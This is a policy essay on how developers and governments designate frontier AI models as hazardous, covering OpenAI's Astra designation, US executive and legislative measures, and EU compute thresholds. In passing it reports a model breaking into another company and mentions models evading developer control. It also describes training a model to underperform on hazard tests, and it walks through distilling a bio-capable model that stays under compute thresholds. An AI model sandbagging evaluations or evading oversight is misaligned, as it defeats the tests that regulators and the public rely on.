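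The most serious designation a developer has given its own model is OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026, internal tests over a few days showed large advances in coding and hacking. OpenAI concluded one evening that it could not rule out the Critical level, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A government agency would be very unlikely to test an unreleased model, reach a conclusion and tell the public that quickly.

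OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It isolated the model's test environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of its weights. It also set up monitors that read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff to risky behaviour.

On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI dropped the phrase "cannot rule out". It said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

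Two days later OpenAI released the model, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first to reach Critical. The company limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. It also warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The system worked in the sense that a test led to a designation, which led to restrictions. But although the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, the framework didn't specify them. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but was still rewriting it eleven days after the first announcement about Astra. So OpenAI decided both that the model was Critical and what would make a Critical model safe enough to release.

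### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Finding that a model meets a threshold is different from being unable to rule it out, although both can lead to the same safeguards. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't show that the model hadn't.

If a model fails a quiz on basic laboratory technique, it almost certainly can't guide a novice through making a weapon. If it passes, it still might not be able to, since plenty of biology students would pass the same quiz. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its tests can likewise only rule a capability out. Once every new model passes such a test, it is useless, and the developer has to build a harder one or assume that the models have the capability.

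It is often correct to assume that a model is hazardous. By the earlier formula, even a 1% chance of hazard can justify designation if failing to designate a hazardous model would be bad enough, and few tests could lower the chance below 1%. OpenAI now voluntarily follows a standard similar to the one in SB 1047's original exemption.

The drawback is that the label becomes less informative, because a High model may have the dangerous ability, or its developer may have had no test hard enough to rule it out. If two companies have identical models, a cautious company with poor tests will designate more of them as High than a careless one, and a regulator who reads only the labels will think the cautious company's models are more dangerous. Developers should therefore publish which of the two findings they made, as OpenAI did with Astra.

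A company can also be so cautious that it plans as though every new model is High. A model then counts as High mostly because it is new, and the label no longer separates one model from another. Treating new models as High is a reasonable starting assumption for a frontier company, but the tests then matter only for deciding whether a model is Critical.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, puts the companies' frameworks into law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. Legislators who don't yet know which rules work can then use the disclosures to write better ones.

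A large frontier developer has to write, publish and follow a safety framework or face a fine. The framework must cover models that only employees use as well as public ones. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state.

California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Singer and colleagues say SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They also list decisions California still has to make, such as which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a framework must be.

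The developer still chooses the thresholds, the tests and the amount of risk it will accept, and OpenAI's governance framework shows how much freedom this allows. The framework also serves as the public summary of the company's safety rules under the EU's Code of Practice, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks to assess. OpenAI sets out three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but because manipulation has no tiers, no score on a manipulation test would put a model in a higher one. Most of the tiers for loss of control are provisional.

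OpenAI (2026) presented the governance framework as explaining how its practices fit the new laws, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. In effect, the laws made the companies' existing method public and, to an uncertain degree, enforceable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to test every three months.

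If a company calls a model High, SB 53 mainly holds the company to what it said it would do with a High model. The law therefore doesn't designate hazardous models the way SB 1047 would have.

### Twelve frameworks, graded

A law that relies on company frameworks is only as good as those frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the most detailed assessment, grades 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for exemplary detail, and gave a vague "we may consider" a lower score than a firm commitment. Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

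The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process.

| Company | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
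| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

Low marks were to be expected, because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was likely to meet yet. Industries like aviation took decades to develop their practices. The researchers also graded only the documents, so a careful company with a short framework would score worse than one that wrote good promises and ignored them. They checked whether a framework contained a threshold and how clearly it was worded, but not whether the threshold was set at the right level.

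SaferAI is not a fully independent grader either. The researchers disclose that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. The criteria come from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this one.

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. None scored more than 10% for setting measurable targets for their safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Almost none had a process for finding dangers that weren't already on their list, a weakness legislatures share.

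A regulator that relies on developers' own tests could demand much more of a typical company by requiring only what some developers already do. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, compared with the median of 18%. For example, Anthropic got full marks for specifying how often it would test, in terms of both time and growth in compute, while seven companies scored 10% or less.

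Other critics reached similar conclusions about individual documents. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version "clearly better but underspecified" and wholly inadequate, especially against models that act on their own in harmful ways.

The SaferAI researchers suggest that current frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold a company to account. A term like "meaningful" is easier to apply inside OpenAI, where an engineer can ask a colleague what it means, than in court, where a case can't be settled that way.

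### Writing, running and marking the test

Under this approach, a developer writes the test, runs it on its own model and marks the result, even though it has a lot of money at stake in the outcome.

One answer is that developers do sometimes fail their own models. OpenAI called Astra Critical when it could have called it High, and restricted the features that security customers would probably have paid most for. It also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This evidence is real but limited. OpenAI made these decisions soon after one of its models had broken into another company, when many people were watching. Nobody can work out from published designations how often the tests miss a dangerous model, because companies announce the models that fail, but a dangerous model that wrongly passes may go unnoticed.

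Internal checks help a little. OpenAI's advisory group documents its reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results or report a breach of the framework. But everyone involved works for the company or sits on its board. Other companies' checks are weaker. Seven of the 12 companies in the SaferAI assessment scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero.

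A better approach would be for a law to set the thresholds, leave the testing to developers and require them to hand over enough detail for someone else to mark the results. Developers have advantages such as early access, computing power and knowledge of the training data, which mostly help them run the tests. These advantages also help somewhat in writing the tests, since a good hacking test has to keep up with the models. But setting a threshold means deciding how much danger the public should accept, and developers have no special authority to do that. Marking requires the full results and some expertise, but it doesn't require large amounts of computing power.

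OpenAI has moved part of the way towards this. Around the start of December 2026, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide thresholds. Each developer would show that its safeguards are adequate before passing the next threshold. They argued that companies shouldn't each set safety standards alone, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Shared thresholds would also help cautious companies, which currently put themselves at a disadvantage when they pause, without knowing whether their rivals apply the same standards.

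OpenAI's proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the thresholds, which it wants to base partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. An agency could make the figures comparable by requiring every developer to use the same texts and the same program. It would still need separate tests for weapons and hacking, because perplexity measures general ability and a model can be good at predicting text without being dangerous.

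## The case for government measuring and deciding

When developers test their own models, the company that decides whether to designate a model as hazardous is also the one that would lose money from the designation. A government agency has no model to sell, and voters can remove the politicians in charge of it if they dislike how much danger the agency accepts.

Government officials can also study dangers that companies can't. OpenAI left nuclear weapons out of its framework partly because so much of the relevant knowledge is classified, but an official with the right clearance can read it. Officials also have information about hacking that companies lack. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a controller that opens and closes valves. The developer can see that the flaw is real. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign networks and protects American military ones, may also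 know how many water plants use that controller and whether a hostile government has already found the flaw. Intelligence agencies also track the people who would carry out an attack, while a software company has little basis for guessing how many there are.

A single agency could also give every model the same test, so its verdicts would be comparable, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's labels.

Finally, a government can protect the systems a model threatens as well as restrict the model. If it learns a month before release that a model can break into hospital software, it can get the software fixed. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank wary of regulation, sees the value of this. It describes a proposal for developers to share models that have new capabilities with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, a few weeks before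 release. Officials could then identify threats and coordinate a response without any new law. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests some models before release.

A government agency can still have a stake in the result, even with no product to sell. A model that is good at hacking is useful to an intelligence agency. Semafor suggests that the American scheme's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with cyber offence as well as defence. If designating a model brings early access to it, the NSA has a reason to designate too many models.

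### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave a group of agencies 60 days to produce a test and a framework for working with developers. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the group.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no other definition of the term, such as a compute limit, a list of skills or a dollar figure for damage. Officials can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

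The director of the NSA then makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and others, none of whom has a veto. The drafting is slightly ambiguous. "Such a determination" follows a clause about choosing the threshold, so it could refer to the threshold, the verdict on each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the director to have both powers.

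Developers take part voluntarily. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the designation, or it can choose not to ask if it would rather not know.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the developer during this time. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the government used its full 30 days and the public got the model two weeks after the partners, the public would get it 44 days after the government did.

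The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let people who run critical infrastructure find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have the same tool. In the same order, the president tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the order has no criteria for choosing partners.

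Under the last clause, none of this may be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president had little choice, since he could not lawfully have required permits without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Designating a model as covered therefore creates no new legal duties. On paper, a mistaken designation does little harm, because the worst result is a request that the company can refuse.

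### What is public about the framework

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones.

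Little more had become public by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the think tank's Adam Conner lists what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's institute, which depends on access to American models.

By early December 2026, neither the NSA nor any developer appears to have publicly named a covered frontier model. Some may still exist, because the order doesn't require anyone to announce them. OpenAI announced and explained its designation of GPT-6 Astra under its own system, but the NSA has not published any view of that model. This contrast is awkward for anyone who favours government designation.

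### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The government took its most forceful action against a model so far without using the order. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order and well before the agencies' deadline, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. It told the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

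The Commerce Department didn't publish its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on export controls. Under those rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without public consultation, as it had done to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein says this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

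He considers the legal theory plausible but uncertain. Exporting a model's weights would fit the rules best, but people who use Fable over the internet never receive the weights. It is also unclear whether using software remotely counts as an export, and the House passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also treats the export rules as a strained fit.

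The two sides gave different accounts of why the letter came. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by his account the company refused. He said the failure was serious enough to make a cyber weapon workable. Anthropic replied that the failure was narrow and exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

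The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on June 30. The shutdown had lasted nineteen days, counting both the first and the last.

In the terms used earlier, this was a decision about risk rather than hazard. The government said that safeguards had failed, and officials published no capability score that Fable had exceeded. That makes the decision hard to assess. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, removing Fable did little to stop attackers, who could have switched to GPT-5.5. If Sacks was right, Fable offered attackers something much more dangerous than GPT-5.5 did. Running the same test on both models would have largely settled the question. The reported reason also explains the loss of Fable better than the loss of Mythos, which had looser safeguards by design and was open only to vetted users.

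Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls what happened in June the "worst version" of a licensing regime, because officials acted after release and without a formal test or an agreed threshold. The criticism is fair, but it is hardly an argument against government testing, since there was no government test. The episode shows what officials do when they are alarmed and have no procedure to follow.

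### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6, on June 26, while Fable was still offline. The company had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

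The government got access first, then trusted partners, then the public, much like the sequence in the executive order. But the framework didn't exist yet, and nobody outside knew what GPT-5.6 had to do to pass.

OpenAI could legally have refused, but the Center for American Progress argues that the offer was voluntary in name only, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches nearly the same conclusion, describing the order as setting up involuntary preapproval in practice. It is hard to disagree, because losing a main product for nineteen days hurts a company far more than delaying a launch by twelve. A sensible executive will therefore say yes whether or not the request has legal force.

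This affects the earlier point that mistaken designations do little harm. If developers feel they have to comply, a mistaken designation leads to a delay as well as a phone call. They also have no formal decision to appeal.

### The power to suspend a model in the Frontier Act

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would explicitly allow the secretary of commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover a small specialised model, just as SB 1047 would not have.

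A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must result from the model doing one of three things: providing help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

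Each new model looks harmless when compared with the last, and the sponsors dealt with this problem neatly. Information doesn't count against a model if people can find it in much the same form elsewhere, but "elsewhere" excludes other foundation models. A developer therefore couldn't excuse its model's answers by showing that a rival's model gives the same ones.

The word "imminent" is less satisfactory. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be present or impending, but the disaster does not. If a model could foreseeably help someone build a weapon that would take five years to make, the risk already exists, and on a literal reading the secretary could suspend the model today. A court might well read the word more narrowly, but it would be better for Congress to say which meaning it intends.

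The procedure has two stages.

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The order lasts for up to 45 days.
2. The secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding with facts and reasons. The final order lasts for 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

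A model could be offline for 135 days before the first renewal. In the meantime, the developer can demand a fast hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer can then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days, and the secretary has to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day.

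Under these rules, the Commerce Department could still have taken Fable offline for nineteen days, since a provisional order lasts more than twice that long. But it would have had to describe the danger, say what would end the suspension, and identify any fix that would work, so Anthropic and Sacks would at least have had a written document to argue about.

The bill gives the secretary a strong power to decide without a matching duty to measure. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making a finding only if the department has already published relevant methods, and a provisional order never needs one. Skipping the assessment is reasonable in an emergency, because an agency that sees a model attacking a power grid shouldn't have to run a benchmark first. Outside assessors who inspect the very largest developers would partly fill the gap in measurement, since they would have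 to refer an imminent danger to the secretary within 72 hours.

The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a hearing in November. The sponsors' agreement has since weakened. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan released an outline of changes that would let stricter state laws survive, but did not release the full revised text. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by December 1, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress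 that the Democrats control.

Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also wanted to give the federal government power to block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies. The negotiators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

### Can a fair test have a secret pass mark?

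The NSA has good reasons to keep its test questions secret. Hickok (2026) criticizes the executive order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secret questions are also much less likely to end up in a model's training data, a constant problem with public benchmarks.

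She complains that the order hides everything else as well. The public won't know where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently, and a developer's own staff may not know either if they lack clearance. Officials who approve drugs or check car safety work with some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that a court can later examine, but the NSA's process has none of these. Days after the order, news reports said that the administration had also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, which removed one of the few public points of comparison.

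Semafor answers the complaint about secrecy by arguing that there is nothing to hide yet, because the science of testing is so immature that the secret framework probably contains no reliable way to certify a model as safe. That may be true, but it is an odd defence of secrecy. If the method is rough, outside experts could help improve it, but only if they can see at least part of it.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, and proposes that the government publish the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping its test methods classified. Export-control officials have done this for decades. For encryption software, they published the key length at which controls applied, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept their assessment methods secret.

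For AI, the public part would be a screen. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the government asked to see any model that used more than 10²⁶ operations or scored above 70% on a public hacking exercise. A developer whose model scored 74% would know it had to call the NSA, which would run the secret test to decide whether the model was covered. The review would delay a harmless model caught by the screen, but the model wouldn't be designated hazardous.

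Hacking ability is harder to define precisely than the length of an encryption key, which is a number. A developer could also aim for a score just below the threshold, or make less effort to bring out the model's full ability during testing. De Mooy accepts that compute is only a rough screen and wants officials to combine it with capability tests, checks for changes after training, and a power to update the criteria. A screen with these flaws still seems much better than none, because at present a developer can't tell before training whether the government will want to see the resulting model.

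She also wants a time limit on reviews, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give reasons. This would have helped with GPT-5.6, where nobody outside could say when the review period had started or what would happen when it ended. But a slow agency could let a hazardous model through by missing the deadline, so allowing release by default only makes sense alongside something like the Frontier Act's emergency power.

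### The NSA as examiner and examining board

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process has enough access to notice.

Many regulators both set standards and make decisions under them. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, writes standards for evidence and then approves drugs under them. The NSA is unusual because it does both in secret, so companies, scientists and judges can't catch its errors as they do a drug regulator's.

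The federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These are organisations such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which do research for a particular agency under long-term agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42. The centres the federation names already have secure buildings and staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials with clearance would still make the final decision.

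This is probably the most practical reform, because it can work without declassifying anything. It would add some time and expense, which the federation considers manageable. The centres would be independent of the AI companies but not of the government, since the Defense Department would choose them and already pays for much of their work. They would be good at spotting a test that measures the wrong thing, but less reliable if a senior official wanted a particular answer.

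The federation also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, publish criteria for trusted partners. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations had early access in August and that nobody had published the rules for choosing them. The choice of partners matters commercially as well as for security, because a bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can fix its systems first and can probably find other uses for the model too.

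### If the decision is political

The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use the system against opponents. It imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election, or holding back one company's model while letting a rival go ahead because the president's family has invested in it. The James Madison Institute, from the other side of politics, likewise warns that a choke point created with good intentions will become a tool of power for whoever inherits it.

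The Fable episode raised this worry in practice. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded to the export directive by celebrating that his department had thrown the company out. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. None of this proves that the motive was political, and the Center itself acknowledges that another administration might have acted the same way. But without a published threshold, the government can't easily show that it would have treated a friendlier company the same.

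The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic with no AI statute or designation scheme, using a law that Congress had written with other exports in mind. Refusing to pass a new law, on the usual view that the government shouldn't have this power at all, would leave that option available. The Frontier Act's sponsors want to remove it by making their procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A determined administration could still claim to be acting on some other ground, such as ordinary export policy, so the clause would help only if judges were willing to question the stated reason.

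Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something close to this a few days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### A scheme that looks only for hackers

The order's designation covers only cyber capability, so it misses models that are dangerous in biology or chemistry alone. The reported exemption for cheaper models would leave another gap. So would the focus on American developers, since an attacker can just as easily download a capable foreign model.

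The narrow scope has advantages. The NSA knows a great deal about breaking into computers and has no special expertise in virology. Hacking is also easier to test than weapon-making, because testers can run a model against a copy of a real network and see whether it gets in, but they cannot ethically ask a volunteer to finish making a nerve agent. Starting with the hazard the agency understands best is sensible, provided that somebody else covers the rest.

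No one in the federal government is responsible for designating models as biologically or chemically dangerous, although CAISI tests frontier models with developers' agreement. Under Senator Maria Cantwell's October proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control and agents that escape from test environments, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check that developers met the standards before release. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could return as its chair in January.

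## The case for using training compute or company size instead

A law that names dangerous capabilities still needs a simple first filter, because otherwise every developer would have to run expensive tests for those capabilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that such a requirement would put many startups out of business, and that most of the effort would go into testing models nobody expected to be dangerous.

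Suppose, using invented figures, that developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year and 10 are hazardous. If 9 of those 10 are among the 30 models that used the most training compute, a regulator can find the 9 by testing those 30, but may have to test all 1,000 to find the tenth. Most regulators would test the 30 and spend some of the savings on testing them properly.

Compute suits this job because a developer can work it out before training starts. For many language models, the number of operations is roughly

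*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that it trains on. A model with 300 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens therefore needs about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over twice the EU's threshold. The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also accept an estimate from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. A company has to do a sum like this anyway to know how many chips it needs.

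*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute. Developers know in advance how much compute a training run will use, so a law can require them to guard the weights during training, before there are any final test results. Outsiders can also check the figure. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, so an inspector could compare a developer's figure with its invoices without seeing the model.

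Compute is also harder to understate than a test score. A developer can lower a model's score on a hacking test by putting less effort into elicitation, or by training the model to do badly on that test, without making it any worse at hacking. To lower the compute figure, the developer has to train the model less, which makes the model worse unless the developer also finds a better method.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add probably the best argument against using capability as the initial trigger for regulation. If finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. That incentive would be bad because governments rely on developers' own research for much of what they know about these dangers.

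### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies, regardless of how any particular model scores. They don't favour a compute threshold either. Their sample clause covers anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

One argument for regulating AI developers rather than individual models is that developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. On this view, AI products can also become more dangerous after release, because developers keep changing them and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

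A rule about companies can also cover dangers that don't belong to any single model. For example, a spy might steal a training method and use it to build a powerful model abroad. Or a developer might have one model that is an excellent autonomous agent but knows nothing about pathogens, and a weaker one that knows a lot about them. Each could be fairly safe alone but dangerous when used together. The company would also report its findings at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

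A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting itself into several firms that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat linked firms as one, and that with so few frontier developers the trick would be obvious. But they admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models from small developers. Their rule would not cover the drug-discovery model in the 2022 experiment, for example, unless its owner were very large.

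A spending threshold is a good way to decide which developers have to look for danger, but a government that wants to restrict particular models would still have to identify which of those developers' models are hazardous.

### How the EU classifies a model

On paper, the EU's criterion is capability. The stricter class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", is for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed the most advanced models. The official texts, on the European Commission's *Article 51* and European Commission's *Article 52* pages, set out this procedure:

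1. If a general-purpose model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.
2. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will.
3. With the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument.
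4. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, including a model below the line. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel.
5. Six months after such a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess it, but only with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

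The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date. It can change the threshold by secondary legislation, but the July 2026 text still sets it at 10²⁵.

For the fourth step, the Commission uses a list of criteria in an annex to the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the list, which begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. The list also includes the number of users, as Heim and Koessler note. These criteria are all evidence of whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model.

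### A large model that claims to be harmless

Suppose a Portuguese company is building a 300-billion-parameter model to help town halls answer letters in 24 languages. Training it will take 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold, so the company notifies the Commission before training starts and argues that the model will be harmless.

The company's best argument is that its model will be mediocre, which it can support with forecasts of benchmark scores far below those of the leading models. The burden of proof is on the company, but it has a decent chance, partly because the European Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and this one exceeds it by only about a factor of two.

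A provider would have a weaker case if it argued that the finished chatbot will refuse questions about weapons. Under the guidelines, safeguards do not keep a model out of the class, although they count towards the provider's duties once the model is in it. The EU therefore classifies models by hazard and considers safeguards later, when assessing risk. Removing virology papers from the training data is a harder case, because it reduces the ability itself. But if the model otherwise matched the best models, it would probably still have high-impact capabilities.

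While the company waits for an answer, it has to meet all the duties of the stricter class. If the Commission accepts its argument, those duties end on the day the company learns of the decision, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

That seems a sensible result for a letter-writing model, but the test behind it is odd. The Commission says that the threshold for "high-impact" will change as models improve. A model that could help a novice make a nerve agent might count as high-impact in the year it was among the best, but not three years later when it was ordinary, even though it would be just as hazardous. SB 1047 had the same problem with a moving baseline.

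### A small model that is dangerous

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, often on text the large one has written. Suppose a company pays for access to another firm's 500-billion-parameter model and has it write 2 trillion tokens, many of them about microbiology. The company then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including those 2 trillion. The small model is mediocre at most things but very good at helping novices make biological weapons.

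Training it takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Writing the text takes about 2 × 10²⁴ more, at two operations per parameter per token. The company has to count those if it keeps the text private, but it doesn't have to count the training of the large model. The total is 3.2 × 10²⁴, about a third of the threshold.

These counting rules can produce strange results. If the company had generated 20 trillion tokens and kept only the best 2 trillion, it would have to count all 20 trillion, which would put the small model over the threshold. If it then published the text, none of the generation would count, and the model would be back under the threshold.

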